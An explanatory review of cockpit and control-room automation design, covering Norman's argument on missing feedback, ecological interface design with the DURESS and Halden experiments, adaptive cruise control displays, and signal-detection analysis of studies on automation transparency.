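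Pilots are less likely to miss a loud alarm, but they can still easily dismiss it. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which sounds when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain. In a simulation, the first useful warning came 18 seconds before impact. But at one large airline that used the system, crews continued the approach after 60% of some 300 warnings. The older version of the system also gave false warnings at certain speeds on some approaches, including the one at Strasbourg.

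These cases support showing the target in full units near what pilots already look at, as the commission recommended. This makes the display easier to notice and understand, but a pilot who trusts the autopilot with the descent may still not check it.

### Norman's argument about feedback

A mode label changes when the automation does something new, but it stays the same while the automation compensates for a growing fault, an effect Bainbridge called camouflage. Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990) describes how this happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific in February 1985.

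The outer right engine slowly lost power, which would have turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated until it no longer could. According to Norman, the crew by then had too little time to work out the cause and act. The aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged. When an autopilot masks a growing disturbance, the crew sees the aircraft flying normally until they have to take over, when it is already hard to control.

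A fuel leak reported in 1987 began in the same way but ended better. The autopilot had been holding the aircraft level without alerting the crew that one side was about 2,000 pounds heavier than the other. The second officer noticed that fuel was dropping in a tank that should not have been feeding any engine, and mentioned it to the captain. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and asked the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. When the autopilot was disconnected, the aircraft began to roll.

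Norman used these cases to argue against the view that cockpits had too much automation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Automation can take over much of the work but cannot handle every abnormal situation, so a person will sometimes have to step in.
2. People can step in effectively only if they know the current state of the system, and for this they need continual feedback.
3. Current automation provides too little feedback. A designer's job seems complete once the device works, and the device does not need to inform the crew in order to work.
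4. The crew therefore learn of a problem late, sometimes only when the automation can no longer cope.
5. None of this is peculiar to automation. People can fail to communicate in the same way, and a machine could be designed to report what it is doing.

He concluded that the fault lies in missing feedback and not in automation as such.

Norman supports the last premise with a thought experiment. A captain hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot, and the engine slowly loses power. The first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would start looking for a cause. The captain has delegated the flying in both cases, but the first officer, unlike the autopilot, tells the crew about the increasing corrections.

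He also describes a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the approach and stopped responding, but the first officer was not alarmed because the captain rarely answered anyway. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

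These examples show that this kind of failure can happen without automation. Feedback may not be enough to prevent it, since the first officer on Cape Cod had working instruments and had himself remarked that the approach was too low.

The autopilot in the fuel-leak case turned the control wheel, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen that it was compensating. "Missing" is therefore also not quite the right word for the feedback. Norman accepts this, saying that the crews had the information but nobody drew their attention to it. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-run of the leak in a Boeing 727 simulator. The second officer again missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. One informal trial proves little, but it suggests that the wheel was a poor signal even for someone who should have known to look for it.

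Pilots need to know how the automation behaves as well as what it is currently doing. During a take-off, the 737 displays a label when the autothrottle is in control, but the label helps only a pilot who knows that the autothrottle will push the thrust levers forward again. Sarter and Woods argue that poor feedback also prevents pilots from learning how the automation behaves.

Norman later shifted his emphasis from missing feedback to complacency. In an essay on automated cars, he recalls the paper as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything, because supervisors become complacent. A new gauge may not help a driver who has stopped paying attention.

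Norman gives good reason to think that automation is badly designed if it doesn't show what it is doing. Testing his stronger claim, that the real problem is poor feedback rather than the amount of automation, requires experiments that vary both. The meta-analysis that Wickens and colleagues defend had too little evidence on displays to settle this.

### Showing how much authority is left

Automation can mask a problem by compensating for it, so a display should show the compensation. Suppose a fuel leak unbalances an aircraft, and the autopilot has to turn the control wheel one more degree every minute to keep the aircraft level. If the autopilot can turn the wheel by at most 10 degrees, the aircraft flies level for ten minutes. The autopilot then reaches its limit, and the pilot has to deal with the whole imbalance at once.

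Most displays would show nothing wrong during those ten minutes. The state display would show the autopilot on, the mode display would correctly show it holding altitude, and the intent display would show an unchanged target. Only a display of how much of its authority the autopilot had used would reveal the problem. If it read "4 of 10 degrees, rising by 1 per minute" after four minutes, the crew would have six minutes to look for the cause.

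Norman thought that any competent programmer could build such a monitor for a known problem, such as a fuel imbalance. But the next problem will involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build a monitor that would recognise unusual compensation in general.

It was also unclear how such a monitor should inform the crew. Norman thought there were already too many alarms with a single fixed threshold, and that they were unreliable. He wanted something closer to the informal talk of an experienced crew, but warned that attempts so far tended to irritate pilots like a "back-seat driver". A silent gauge doesn't irritate pilots in this way, but like the mode label at Strasbourg, it works only if someone looks at it.

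## Ecological interface design: showing the state of the work itself

Norman wanted a monitor that would recognise unusual compensation whatever its cause, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build one. Ecological interface design partly solves this problem by displaying the constraints of the work domain, which is the process being controlled, not the automation controlling it. A constraint is a relationship that holds as long as the equipment works as designed. For example, water that flows into an intact tank either stays there or leaves through the outlet. A leak breaks this relationship whether or not an engineer foresaw it, so an operator who can see the relationship on screen might notice the leak.

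Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, proposed ecological interface design for nuclear plants and other workplaces where people cannot see the process they control. They took the word "ecological" from the psychologist James Gibson, who held that people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. Someone looking at a low wall, for example, sees a place to sit without first measuring its height. Nobody can see a reactor's heat balance this way, so Vicente and Rasmussen wanted the screen to give it a visible shape. They also wanted the computer to be as "transparent" as possible, meaning that people should be able to see through it.

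### One indicator for every sensor

Most control rooms of the time used a simpler design, with a separate dial or number for every sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen criticised this design using the psychologist Sverker Runeson's distinction between rote and smart instruments. A ruler is a rote instrument that measures only length, so finding the area of a triangle with it requires knowing the formula and doing the calculation. A polar planimeter is a smart instrument that measures the area of any flat figure directly. Its user needs no formula, but cannot use it for much else.

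In Vicente and Rasmussen's thought experiment, someone has to tie a shoe without touching or seeing it. She types commands to two robot arms and watches 15 dials, which give the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. If a lace snaps, anyone looking at the shoe would see it at once, but she has to infer the break from an odd combination of coordinates because no dial measures whether a lace is whole.

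The example exaggerates, as its inventors admitted, but real panels have the same two weaknesses. Some of the information the operator needs may be missing because no sensor measures it. The rest may be split across separate readings, so the operator has to remember how they relate and do the arithmetic while something is going wrong. A computer screen that displays the same separate numbers is no better than the dials.

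### DURESS and the abstraction hierarchy

Vicente and Rasmussen demonstrated ecological interface design on DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a small simulated plant. Two sets of pipes, each with its own pump, carry water to two reservoirs. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while each supplies a required flow of water. The controls are six valves, two pumps and two heaters, and each adjustment takes time to show its effect. Heating an empty reservoir can damage it.

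Before drawing anything, the designer describes the plant with an abstraction hierarchy, which represents the work domain at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical form.

| Level | What it describes | In DURESS | On the ecological display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Enough water, at 40 °C or 20 °C | Targets on the outflow and temperature scales |
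| Abstract function | The quantities and laws on which the purpose depends | Stores and flows of mass and energy | Two balance diagrams and a temperature diagram |
| Generalised function | The processes that move those quantities | Adding, storing, heating and removing water | Bars for flow and heating rates |
| Physical function | The components and their settings | Valves, pumps and heaters | Pointers on scales, and on/off labels |
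| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | Layout of pipes and reservoirs | A simple map of the connections |

Every level describes the same plant. The level above gives the reason for something, and the level below gives the means of achieving it. For example, the heater exists to heat water, which adds energy to the reservoir and so keeps it at 40 °C. An ordinary piping diagram with the targets marked covers the top level and the bottom two, and the ecological display adds the two levels in between.

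The links between levels also reveal side effects. The amount of water in a reservoir depends only on the mass balance, but its temperature depends on both the mass and energy balances, because it is determined by the energy per kilogram. An operator who corrects the temperature first and then adds water will have to correct the temperature again.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Operators reason from physical laws only some of the time. Rasmussen had earlier distinguished three levels of cognitive control, or ways people govern their own actions. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and needs little deliberate thought, like keeping a car in its lane. Rule-based behaviour pairs a familiar sign with a stored response, like braking at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour applies when no stored response fits and a person has to work out what is happening from an understanding of the system.

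Vicente and Rasmussen (1988), in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, wanted displays to support all three levels without forcing people to a higher one than the task requires. Ecological interface design has a principle for each:

- To support skills, let operators act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve's pointer with a mouse. The parts of the display should group together in the same way as the operator's movements.
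- To support rules, give each constraint of the process its own visible shape, so that the sign that triggers a habit reflects the real state of the process.
- To support knowledge, represent the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy, so that an operator without a rule can reason from purposes and laws down to valves.

The principle for rules addresses a common mistake made out of habit. An operator who sees a low water level may open the inlet, which is usually right, but if the reservoir is leaking, the added water hides the leak. A shape that shows inflow and outflow as well as the level would look different when there is a leak.

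Bainbridge speculated that people who take in a display without effort may learn less about the plant. Vicente and Rasmussen expected the opposite, because their display makes the plant's structure visible to anyone who practises with it. They cited an experiment on a similar system in which most people took 12 trials to discover that they should stabilise the water before the temperature, and predicted that operators would discover this sooner with the ecological display. They still considered it essential to train operators for faults, which operators rarely experience. They also accepted that a display that is easier to perceive might be worse for problem solving, which they would have prioritised in that case.

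### Drawing the two balances

Let M be the mass of water in a reservoir, and let W_in and W_out be the flows in and out. The mass balance is:

dM/dt = W_in − W_out

The stored water changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow. The display shows inflow as a horizontal bar at the top and outflow as a horizontal bar at the bottom, with a line joining their ends. A scale at the side shows how much water the reservoir holds. When the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay constant. When more water leaves than enters, the bottom bar is longer and the shape resembles a funnel that is wider at the bottom, which makes it easy to picture the water draining away. The further the line leans, the faster the level should change.

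The energy balance has the same form, with an extra source:

dE/dt = H_feed + H_heater − H_out

Here E is the heat energy in the reservoir, H_feed is the rate at which incoming water adds energy, H_heater is the rate at which the heater adds it, and H_out is the rate at which outgoing water removes it. The display uses the same kind of shape, but divides the top bar into a light part for the incoming water and a dark part for the heater.

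A third diagram joins the two. If energy is counted from 0 °C, the temperature is:

T = E / (M × c)

where c is the specific heat of water, about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. For example, 600 kg of water at 40 °C holds about 100,000 kilojoules. The same energy in 1,200 kg of water gives a temperature of only 20 °C. The display represents this with a diagonal line that gets steeper as the reservoir fills. Another line runs across from the energy scale, meets the diagonal and drops to the temperature scale, like a beam of light off a tilted mirror. When the diagonal is steeper, the same energy leads to a lower temperature.

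These shapes help an operator narrow down a problem. If the temperature drifts and the diagonal has moved, the cause is in the water. If the diagonal hasn't moved, the cause is in the energy, and the operator can check whether the input or the output has changed. If the input has changed, the two shades show whether the change came from the heater or the incoming water. A blocked valve is easier still to identify, because its pointer shows it open while the flow bar beside it is at zero.

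### A leak that nobody planned for

Suppose 5 kg of water flows into a reservoir each second and 4 kg flows out through the outlet. The stored water should rise by 1 kg per second, but it falls by 0.5 kg per second. The difference is:

5 − 4 − (−0.5) = 1.5 kg per second

So 1.5 kg of water is escaping every second by a route that the diagram doesn't show. On separate dials, all three readings could look normal. If the reservoir holds 600 kg and a low-level alarm sounds at 300 kg, the alarm sounds after ten minutes, when 900 kg of water has already escaped. On the ecological display, the line between the bars leans as it does when a reservoir is filling, but the level is falling. The operator can see this contradiction well before the alarm, even without suspecting a leak.

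The display also helps reveal faults that automatic control hides, a problem Bainbridge called camouflage. Suppose an automatic controller keeps the level steady by raising the inflow to 5.5 kg per second. A display of the level alone would show nothing wrong. But the mass balance still shows 1.5 kg per second more coming in than going out, so the reservoir should be filling. Norman's general monitor is therefore possible for mass, energy and anything else that obeys a conservation law, provided that sensors measure the flows.

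The leak breaks the designer's assumption that the outlet is the only way out, but mass is still conserved. This is why Vicente and Rasmussen expected conservation laws to remain a basis for control during unforeseen faults. They also recognised a limit, since operators have to trust the designer to have included the right properties. In the shoelace example, the tension of the lace would help to diagnose the break, but no dial measures it because nobody thought it relevant.

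Operators also have to notice the contradiction. In the example, the level falls by only 5% of its starting value in the first minute, so someone who glances at the screen may see the leaning line and miss the movement. The computer has all three readings and could do the subtraction itself, a point Bainbridge also made about target values. An alarm on the unexplained 1.5 kg per second would be harder to miss than a shape, and the shape would then help the operator understand what the alarm meant.

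### Experiments on DURESS

Vicente and Rasmussen had not tested their display when they published it in 1990. They thought experiments should settle only the form of a display, because analysis could establish what it should contain. They noted that operators had liked a similar display in a working experimental reactor, but this does not show that the display helped them run the reactor.

Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, did test the content, comparing a DURESS display of physical information alone with one that added functional information from the higher levels. Novices and experts in the theory of heat and fluid flow watched the plant behave normally, develop a fault or behave at random. They then had to diagnose what had happened and recall the state of the system. The recall test draws on research into expertise, which found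 that chess masters remember real positions far better than beginners do but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

Vicente cautiously concluded that the results as a whole were consistent with the functional display supporting problem solving better, because it matched the experts' mental model. The participants only watched, so the experiment tested whether they understood a fault, not whether they could deal with it. The physical display in the 1990 paper left out both the flow rates and the balance diagrams. If the 1991 version did the same, any benefit might have come simply from seeing the flow rates, however the display drew them.

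*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a longer experiment, in which people ran an interactive version called DURESS II for six months with either an ecological display or a traditional piping diagram. They started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and managed both routine and non-routine faults. At the end they switched displays. The switch is a sensible way to examine Bainbridge's worry, because someone who has learned only to keep shapes upright will struggle with a display that doesn't have them.

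*Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) reports that the laboratory studies show ecological displays can lead to more effective monitoring and control. But DURESS has two reservoirs and a handful of valves, far less than a real control room has to display.

### Experiments with professional operators

Jamieson tested professional operators in an industrial petrochemical simulator, where they had to monitor the process, diagnose faults and respond to them. He compared the displays in current use with two ecological sets, one based only on the work domain and one that also included information about the operators' tasks.

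Operators with the purely ecological set finished trials faster and took fewer control actions than those with the current displays. Operators with the combined set did too, and they also diagnosed faults better and earned higher performance scores. Finishing quickly with few actions is useful, but those actions can still be wrong. Ecological displays are supposed to improve diagnosis, and in this experiment they did so only when combined with the task information.

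*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar test at Halden, Norway, in a full-scale simulator of a boiling-water reactor. Six licensed crews from the plant that the simulator copies took part. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the study used only the turbine operators' results.

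The crews used three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's old wall panels on computer screens. The advanced set added some graphics and small trend charts. The ecological set showed functional information such as flows of mass and energy. Each crew worked through six scenarios, and the plant's procedures could resolve the faults in only three of them. In the first 5 to 10 minutes of each scenario, the operators could detect the problem before any alarm sounded. They then usually had another 30 to 40 minutes to deal with it. Process experts had written the best responses in advance, and one expert gave the operators points for carrying them out.

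After adjustment for workload, the ecological displays had a marked advantage before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. Differences in every other situation were negligible, and display type had no significant effect averaged over all situations (p = 0.41). The interaction between display and phase was significant (p < 0.01), as was the more informative interaction between display, scenario and phase (p = 0.02), which accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. The ecological displays also had an advantage in situation awareness, but only in scenarios that went beyond the procedures.

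This is good evidence for the central idea, since the displays are designed to help with unforeseen faults. But the theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm in the same scenarios, and none appeared. In terms of the intervention chain, the displays helped operators notice and understand an unfamiliar problem, but there was no sign that they helped them act on it.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because each combination of display and scenario type had only six runs, one per crew. The expert scored the operators while watching them work, and could presumably tell which displays they were using. The operators also had more reason to expect trouble than they would on a quiet night shift, because they faced three eventful scenarios in a day, each with only a few minutes of waiting. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching applies to shapes as much as to dials, and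 the Halden experiment did not test it.

### When a sensor is wrong

An ecological display combines several readings into one picture, so a single bad sensor can distort all of it. In the leak example, perhaps no water is escaping and the inflow meter reads 5 kg per second when only 3.5 is arriving. The stored water would then also fall by 0.5 kg per second.

Separate dials would be just as wrong, though, and would give the operator less chance of finding out. A second constraint can sometimes identify the bad sensor. Suppose the incoming water is at 10 °C and the heater supplies just enough energy to warm 5 kg per second to 40 °C. If the reservoir is leaking, it stays at 40 °C, because the escaping water takes its own share of the heat with it. If only 3.5 kg per second is arriving, the heater has less water to warm, and the temperature climbs towards:

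10 + 30 × (5 / 3.5) ≈ 53 °C

A rising temperature therefore suggests that the inflow meter is wrong. But the temperature would stay at 40 °C with a leak, a faulty outflow meter or a faulty level gauge, so an operator who sees a steady temperature still has to send someone to look at the reservoir.

### The cost of the analysis

The designer has to work out the five levels for a real plant and then invent a shape for every important relationship. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that their principles were not a cookbook. *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring* (Upton, Doherty and O'Regan, 2007) found the visual principles quite abstract and sometimes hard to apply, and proposed a more structured way to get from the analysis to the graphics.

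*Does ecological interface design scale up to industrial plants?* (Dinadis and Vicente, 1995) presents a prototype for the feedwater subsystem of a simulated power plant. The prototype shows that designers can build an ecological display for a larger system, but it covers only one subsystem, far less than a whole plant. The Halden team also limited itself to the turbine side.

Jamieson's results suggest that ecological interface design takes more work than the original method implies. If operators diagnose faults better only when the display includes task information, designers have to analyse the tasks as well as the work domain. In *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design*, Jamieson, Miller and colleagues (2007) describe how they combined several methods of analysis for the petrochemical displays. The work-domain analysis still has a distinct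 purpose, because a task analysis covers only the tasks that someone has thought of.

Whether an ecological display is worthwhile depends on how often unforeseen faults occur and how much damage they do. Judging by the Halden results, a plant with good procedures for almost all its problems would gain little. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain*, blame the nuclear industry's slow adoption on a shortage of tests in realistic settings. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of the method since 1992 and found that designers varied in how they used it. An experiment on an "ecological" display may therefore test one team's interpretation of the method, a problem that also affects experiments on the SAT levels.

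### Work that physical laws do not govern

The method extends fairly naturally to other physical systems. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) reviews displays for pilots and air traffic controllers. One draws the aircraft's best possible climb against the terrain ahead, so a pilot can see whether the aircraft can clear a ridge. The display shows the constraint, here the aircraft's performance, before the pilot needs it.

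Aircraft also raise a difficulty that DURESS did not, because pilots have to manage the next few seconds, the next few minutes and the whole flight, and different constraints matter for each. For example, fuel matters a great deal when planning the next hour but hardly at all during a manoeuvre to avoid a mountain. Most of the displays that van Paassen and colleagues describe support only one of these time spans, and the researchers say that designers have yet to build one that integrates several.

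People's intentions are a more serious problem. Wong, Sallis and O'Hare (1998), in *The ecological approach to interface design*, point out that the approach developed around physically connected systems and that it was unclear how well it would suit work governed by human purposes. In an office that schedules hospital appointments, for example, no law of nature determines how many patients will turn up or whether a doctor will decide to see an urgent case first.

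A designer can still put the rules of such work in the hierarchy. *Ecological Automation Design* (Amelink, 2010) does this for sailboat racing, with the racing rules at the higher levels and the conservation of energy at the lower ones. But people can change a rule or break it for a good reason. An unexplained loss of water from a reservoir means a leak or a bad sensor, but a clinic may double-book a slot either by mistake or to make up for frequent missed appointments. The display can show that something unusual has happened, but the supervisor has to judge whether it is an error.

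Some non-physical work has sums that must balance. In a research project, for example, the number of participants analysed should equal the number recruited minus the number excluded. A display can show these sums much as it shows the water balance in DURESS. The method will probably work best in domains with many such checks, and worst where the work is mostly a matter of preference.

### Leaving out the automation

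Ecological interface design originally described the process but not whatever controlled it. This is a serious omission because, as Endsley noted, supervisors have to keep track of both. A perfect picture of the reservoirs would not show that a controller had been raising the inflow for the past hour, or that the inlet valve was almost fully open.

Amelink opens with the fatal crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 on its approach to Amsterdam in February 2009. A failed radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had put the autothrottle into the wrong mode. Amelink quotes the Dutch Safety Board's finding that the crew had no information about how the altimeter's failure affected the autothrottle. The only indication of the wrong mode was the word "RETARD" on the main flight displays. A display of the aircraft's energy could have shown the crew that they were losing speed,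 but not that the automation was responsible.

Amelink first tried to fit the automation into the same hierarchy as the process. When he did this with an existing autopilot that manages an aircraft's total energy, the amount of detail obscured the principles he wanted to show. He then gave each level of control, from keeping the aircraft stable to carrying out the mission, its own hierarchy and nested the hierarchies. He used this structure to design a system for controlling several small drones from a laptop. The structure helped the designers see how automating one level changed the work above it, although he says it did not by itself make the design less complex.

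In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) took a more direct approach, drawing the automation's limits on the same picture as the work. Adaptive cruise control accelerates and brakes to keep a set gap to the car ahead. The simulated version in their experiment kept a gap of 1.5 seconds and could brake at no more than 0.28 g, a third of the car's braking power. If the car ahead braked harder than that, the driver had to take over.

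The display was a single yellow shape on the dashboard. It moved down as the gap to the car ahead shrank, grew taller as the time to a possible collision fell, and grew wider as the closing speed rose. It was a triangle when the driver was closing in on the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the 1.5-second gap and the limit of the system's braking. If the shape crossed the braking lines, the automation could not brake any harder. Norman's aircraft had no such display of the automation's remaining authority.

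Seppelt and Lee tested the display with 24 drivers in a simulator, half of whom had it. Each driver made two 20-minute drives with cruise control available, one in heavy traffic and one in rain. In traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked too hard for the system. Drivers without the display took longer to respond as these failures became more severe, while those with it responded faster, and their response times stayed about the same regardless of severity. Drivers without the display had five collisions, and drivers with it had none.

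The display did not seem to distract the drivers. During the drives, they also listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In the rain, drivers with the display answered in an average of 2.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and they were no less accurate. In traffic, the difference was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance.

These results are encouraging, particularly because they concern drivers' actions as well as their awareness. But five collisions is a small number, and the same driver may have had more than one. The share of safe interventions did not differ significantly between the groups. The comparison group had no display of the gap, so showing it as a plain number might have helped too. Each drive also included up to 44 failures, which would keep drivers alert. Seppelt and Lee suggest that the display might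 help even more when failures are rare, since drivers would then be less watchful. It might equally help less, because drivers who have seen thousands of harmless triangles may stop looking at them.

In the rain, the display did not improve drivers' responses to failures. Rain could blind the radar for several seconds, and the car then sped up because the system detected nothing ahead. The shape was meant to show this by turning paler as the rain got heavier and freezing when the radar failed, but the fading colour made the freeze harder to see. Drivers also tended to switch cruise control off in the rain, which left only 46 brake responses to analyse. In traffic, drivers could see the brake lights that explained the shape, but nothing on the road showed that the radar was blinded. They therefore relied more on the display in the rain, even though it showed that failure less clearly.

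## Whether transparent displays help people catch the automation's errors

Seppelt and Lee could judge their display by how quickly drivers braked. Most experiments on seeing-into transparency use a simpler task, in which a person accepts or rejects a machine's recommendation. The results are easy to score. However, a supervisor's main job is to catch the machine's mistakes, and the usual scores can improve even if people catch no more of them.

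### How researchers score the use of advice

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct recommendations that a person accepts. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects, which equals 1 minus F.

Either rate can mislead without the other. For example, someone who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and catches no errors. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell two kinds of thing apart, therefore combines H and F in two ways:

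d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias, c, measures which way the person leans when unsure, and is negative when they lean towards agreeing with the machine.

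Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, and 75 of them are right. The table compares an original screen with two invented redesigns.

| Screen | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice caught (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 60 | 15 |
| Redesign A | 0.88 | 0.60 | 1.43 | −0.46 | 66 | 15 |
| Redesign B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.42 | −0.13 | 60 | 18 |

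Both redesigns raise sensitivity (d′) by almost the same amount, but only B helps people catch more errors. A study that reported only d′ would show almost no difference between them, and one that reported only overall accuracy would make A look better, with 81 correct decisions to B's 78.

A's gain in sensitivity, to 1.43, did not help people catch more errors because they also leaned further towards agreeing with the advice. If their bias had stayed the same, they would have accepted about 84% of the right advice and rejected about 66% of the wrong advice.

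### An experiment with uninhabited vehicles

Real displays can behave like redesign A. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 undergraduates each choose uninhabited vehicles, such as drones and crewless boats, for 200 missions. For each mission, software called the Recommender compared two vehicles and recommended one as Plan A. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along its path. Students had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B, and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

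The Recommender was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition, miscalculated a condition's effect, or done both. The less transparent display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. The more transparent one added its assessment of each factor and a graph of its calculations, including the conditions it had used. If it had left out the rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph.

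Each student completed 100 missions with each display. In a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the Recommender made a mistake that did not change its advice, so students who rejected the advice whenever they spotted a mistake would sometimes be wrong.

| Measure | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity, d′ (average of individual scores) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
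| Bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. In 100 missions, students with the more transparent display accepted about four more of the 75 correct recommendations. Students caught about 18 of the 25 wrong ones with either display. They rated the more transparent display easier to use.

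Students could have found every one of the Recommender's errors by comparing the graph with the map, yet they still accepted more than a quarter of its wrong advice. The experiment did not record where they looked, so it cannot show whether they failed to notice that the symbol was missing or noticed and accepted the advice anyway.

The students had also completed 20 practice missions without advice, and chose the right vehicle in about 83% of them. Judging by Tatasciore and colleagues' figures, they did no better with the advice and the less transparent display, though they decided faster. With the more transparent display, they did about four percentage points better than in practice. The comparison is rough, because the practice came first and people improve.

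Leaning further towards the machine was not necessarily a mistake. If every mistake costs the same and 75% of the advice is right, signal detection theory gives the bias that leads to the fewest mistakes:

best c = ln(0.25 / 0.75) / d′

At a sensitivity of 2.15, the best bias is about −0.51, so the students, at −0.39, agreed slightly less readily than they should have. But if accepting wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the 0.25 becomes 0.75 and the best bias is 0. If it is more harmful than that, people should lean towards rejecting. An undetected error in a cockpit or a power station can easily do far more harm than a needless check, so a shift that improves a student's score could be dangerous there.

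### Confidence labels

For 67 of the students, each recommendation also carried a label describing the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. The researchers thought that a "somewhat confident" label might prompt students to study the graph more closely, which would make the transparent display more useful.

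The labels had no overall effect on any measure, and did not make the transparent display more useful. Students did use them, however. They caught 74% of the errors in "somewhat confident" advice and 64% of those in "highly confident" advice. In 100 missions, there were 20 errors of the first kind and 5 of the second, so on average they caught:

20 × 0.74 + 5 × 0.64 = 18

Students without labels also caught about 18, so the labels changed which errors people caught but not how many. This could do more harm than good, because the labels make people less likely to catch mistakes the automation makes with high confidence, such as those caused by a broken sensor.

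Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had a decision aid for ice on the wings. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it. Many reported doing this, although it meant they also rejected low-confidence advice that was right. In the students' experiment, "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time, so rejecting all of it would have meant rejecting more right advice than wrong.

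Other confidence displays have had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley had people judge, with a machine's help, whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. Showing the machine's certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage made no difference. Wiczorek and Manzey had more success with alarms that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high". Their participants also had a second task, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that busy people depend more on a cue about when to check. Most supervisors are busy, so graded alarms deserve more testing in realistic work.

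### What the reviews found

Three reviews have examined whether transparency helps in general. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed experiments relevant to safety-critical work that compared more and less transparent automation. It selected 17 articles from an initial 1,714 and found a generally favourable trend for transparency.

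The results depended on what people had to do. In six studies they responded to the automation's proposals, and transparency tended to help them use the proposals correctly without adding to their workload. One of these studies, about defending a base with uninhabited vehicles, found more correct rejections as well as more correct acceptances, so the pattern in the 2024 experiment does not always occur. In five studies people supervised the automation and stepped in when necessary, and the results were moderately positive. In the remaining six studies people only monitored the automation, and there was too little evidence on performance to conclude much.

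Twelve of the 17 studies tested students or other non-experts. Of the four that tested people with relevant experience, two tested car drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Only five studies measured situation awareness, workload and performance together.

The second review, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), pooled a much larger set of studies and has the most encouraging figures. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives the review's effect sizes. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

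| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine tasks | When automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

With transparent displays, people made fewer errors even when the automation failed, which is direct evidence that transparency helps people intervene. But the benefit was less than half as large as in routine work, and dependence on the automation rose about four times as much. The last two figures in the right-hand column are hard to reconcile, since people who depend more on failing automation should make more errors. The two figures may come from different experiments.

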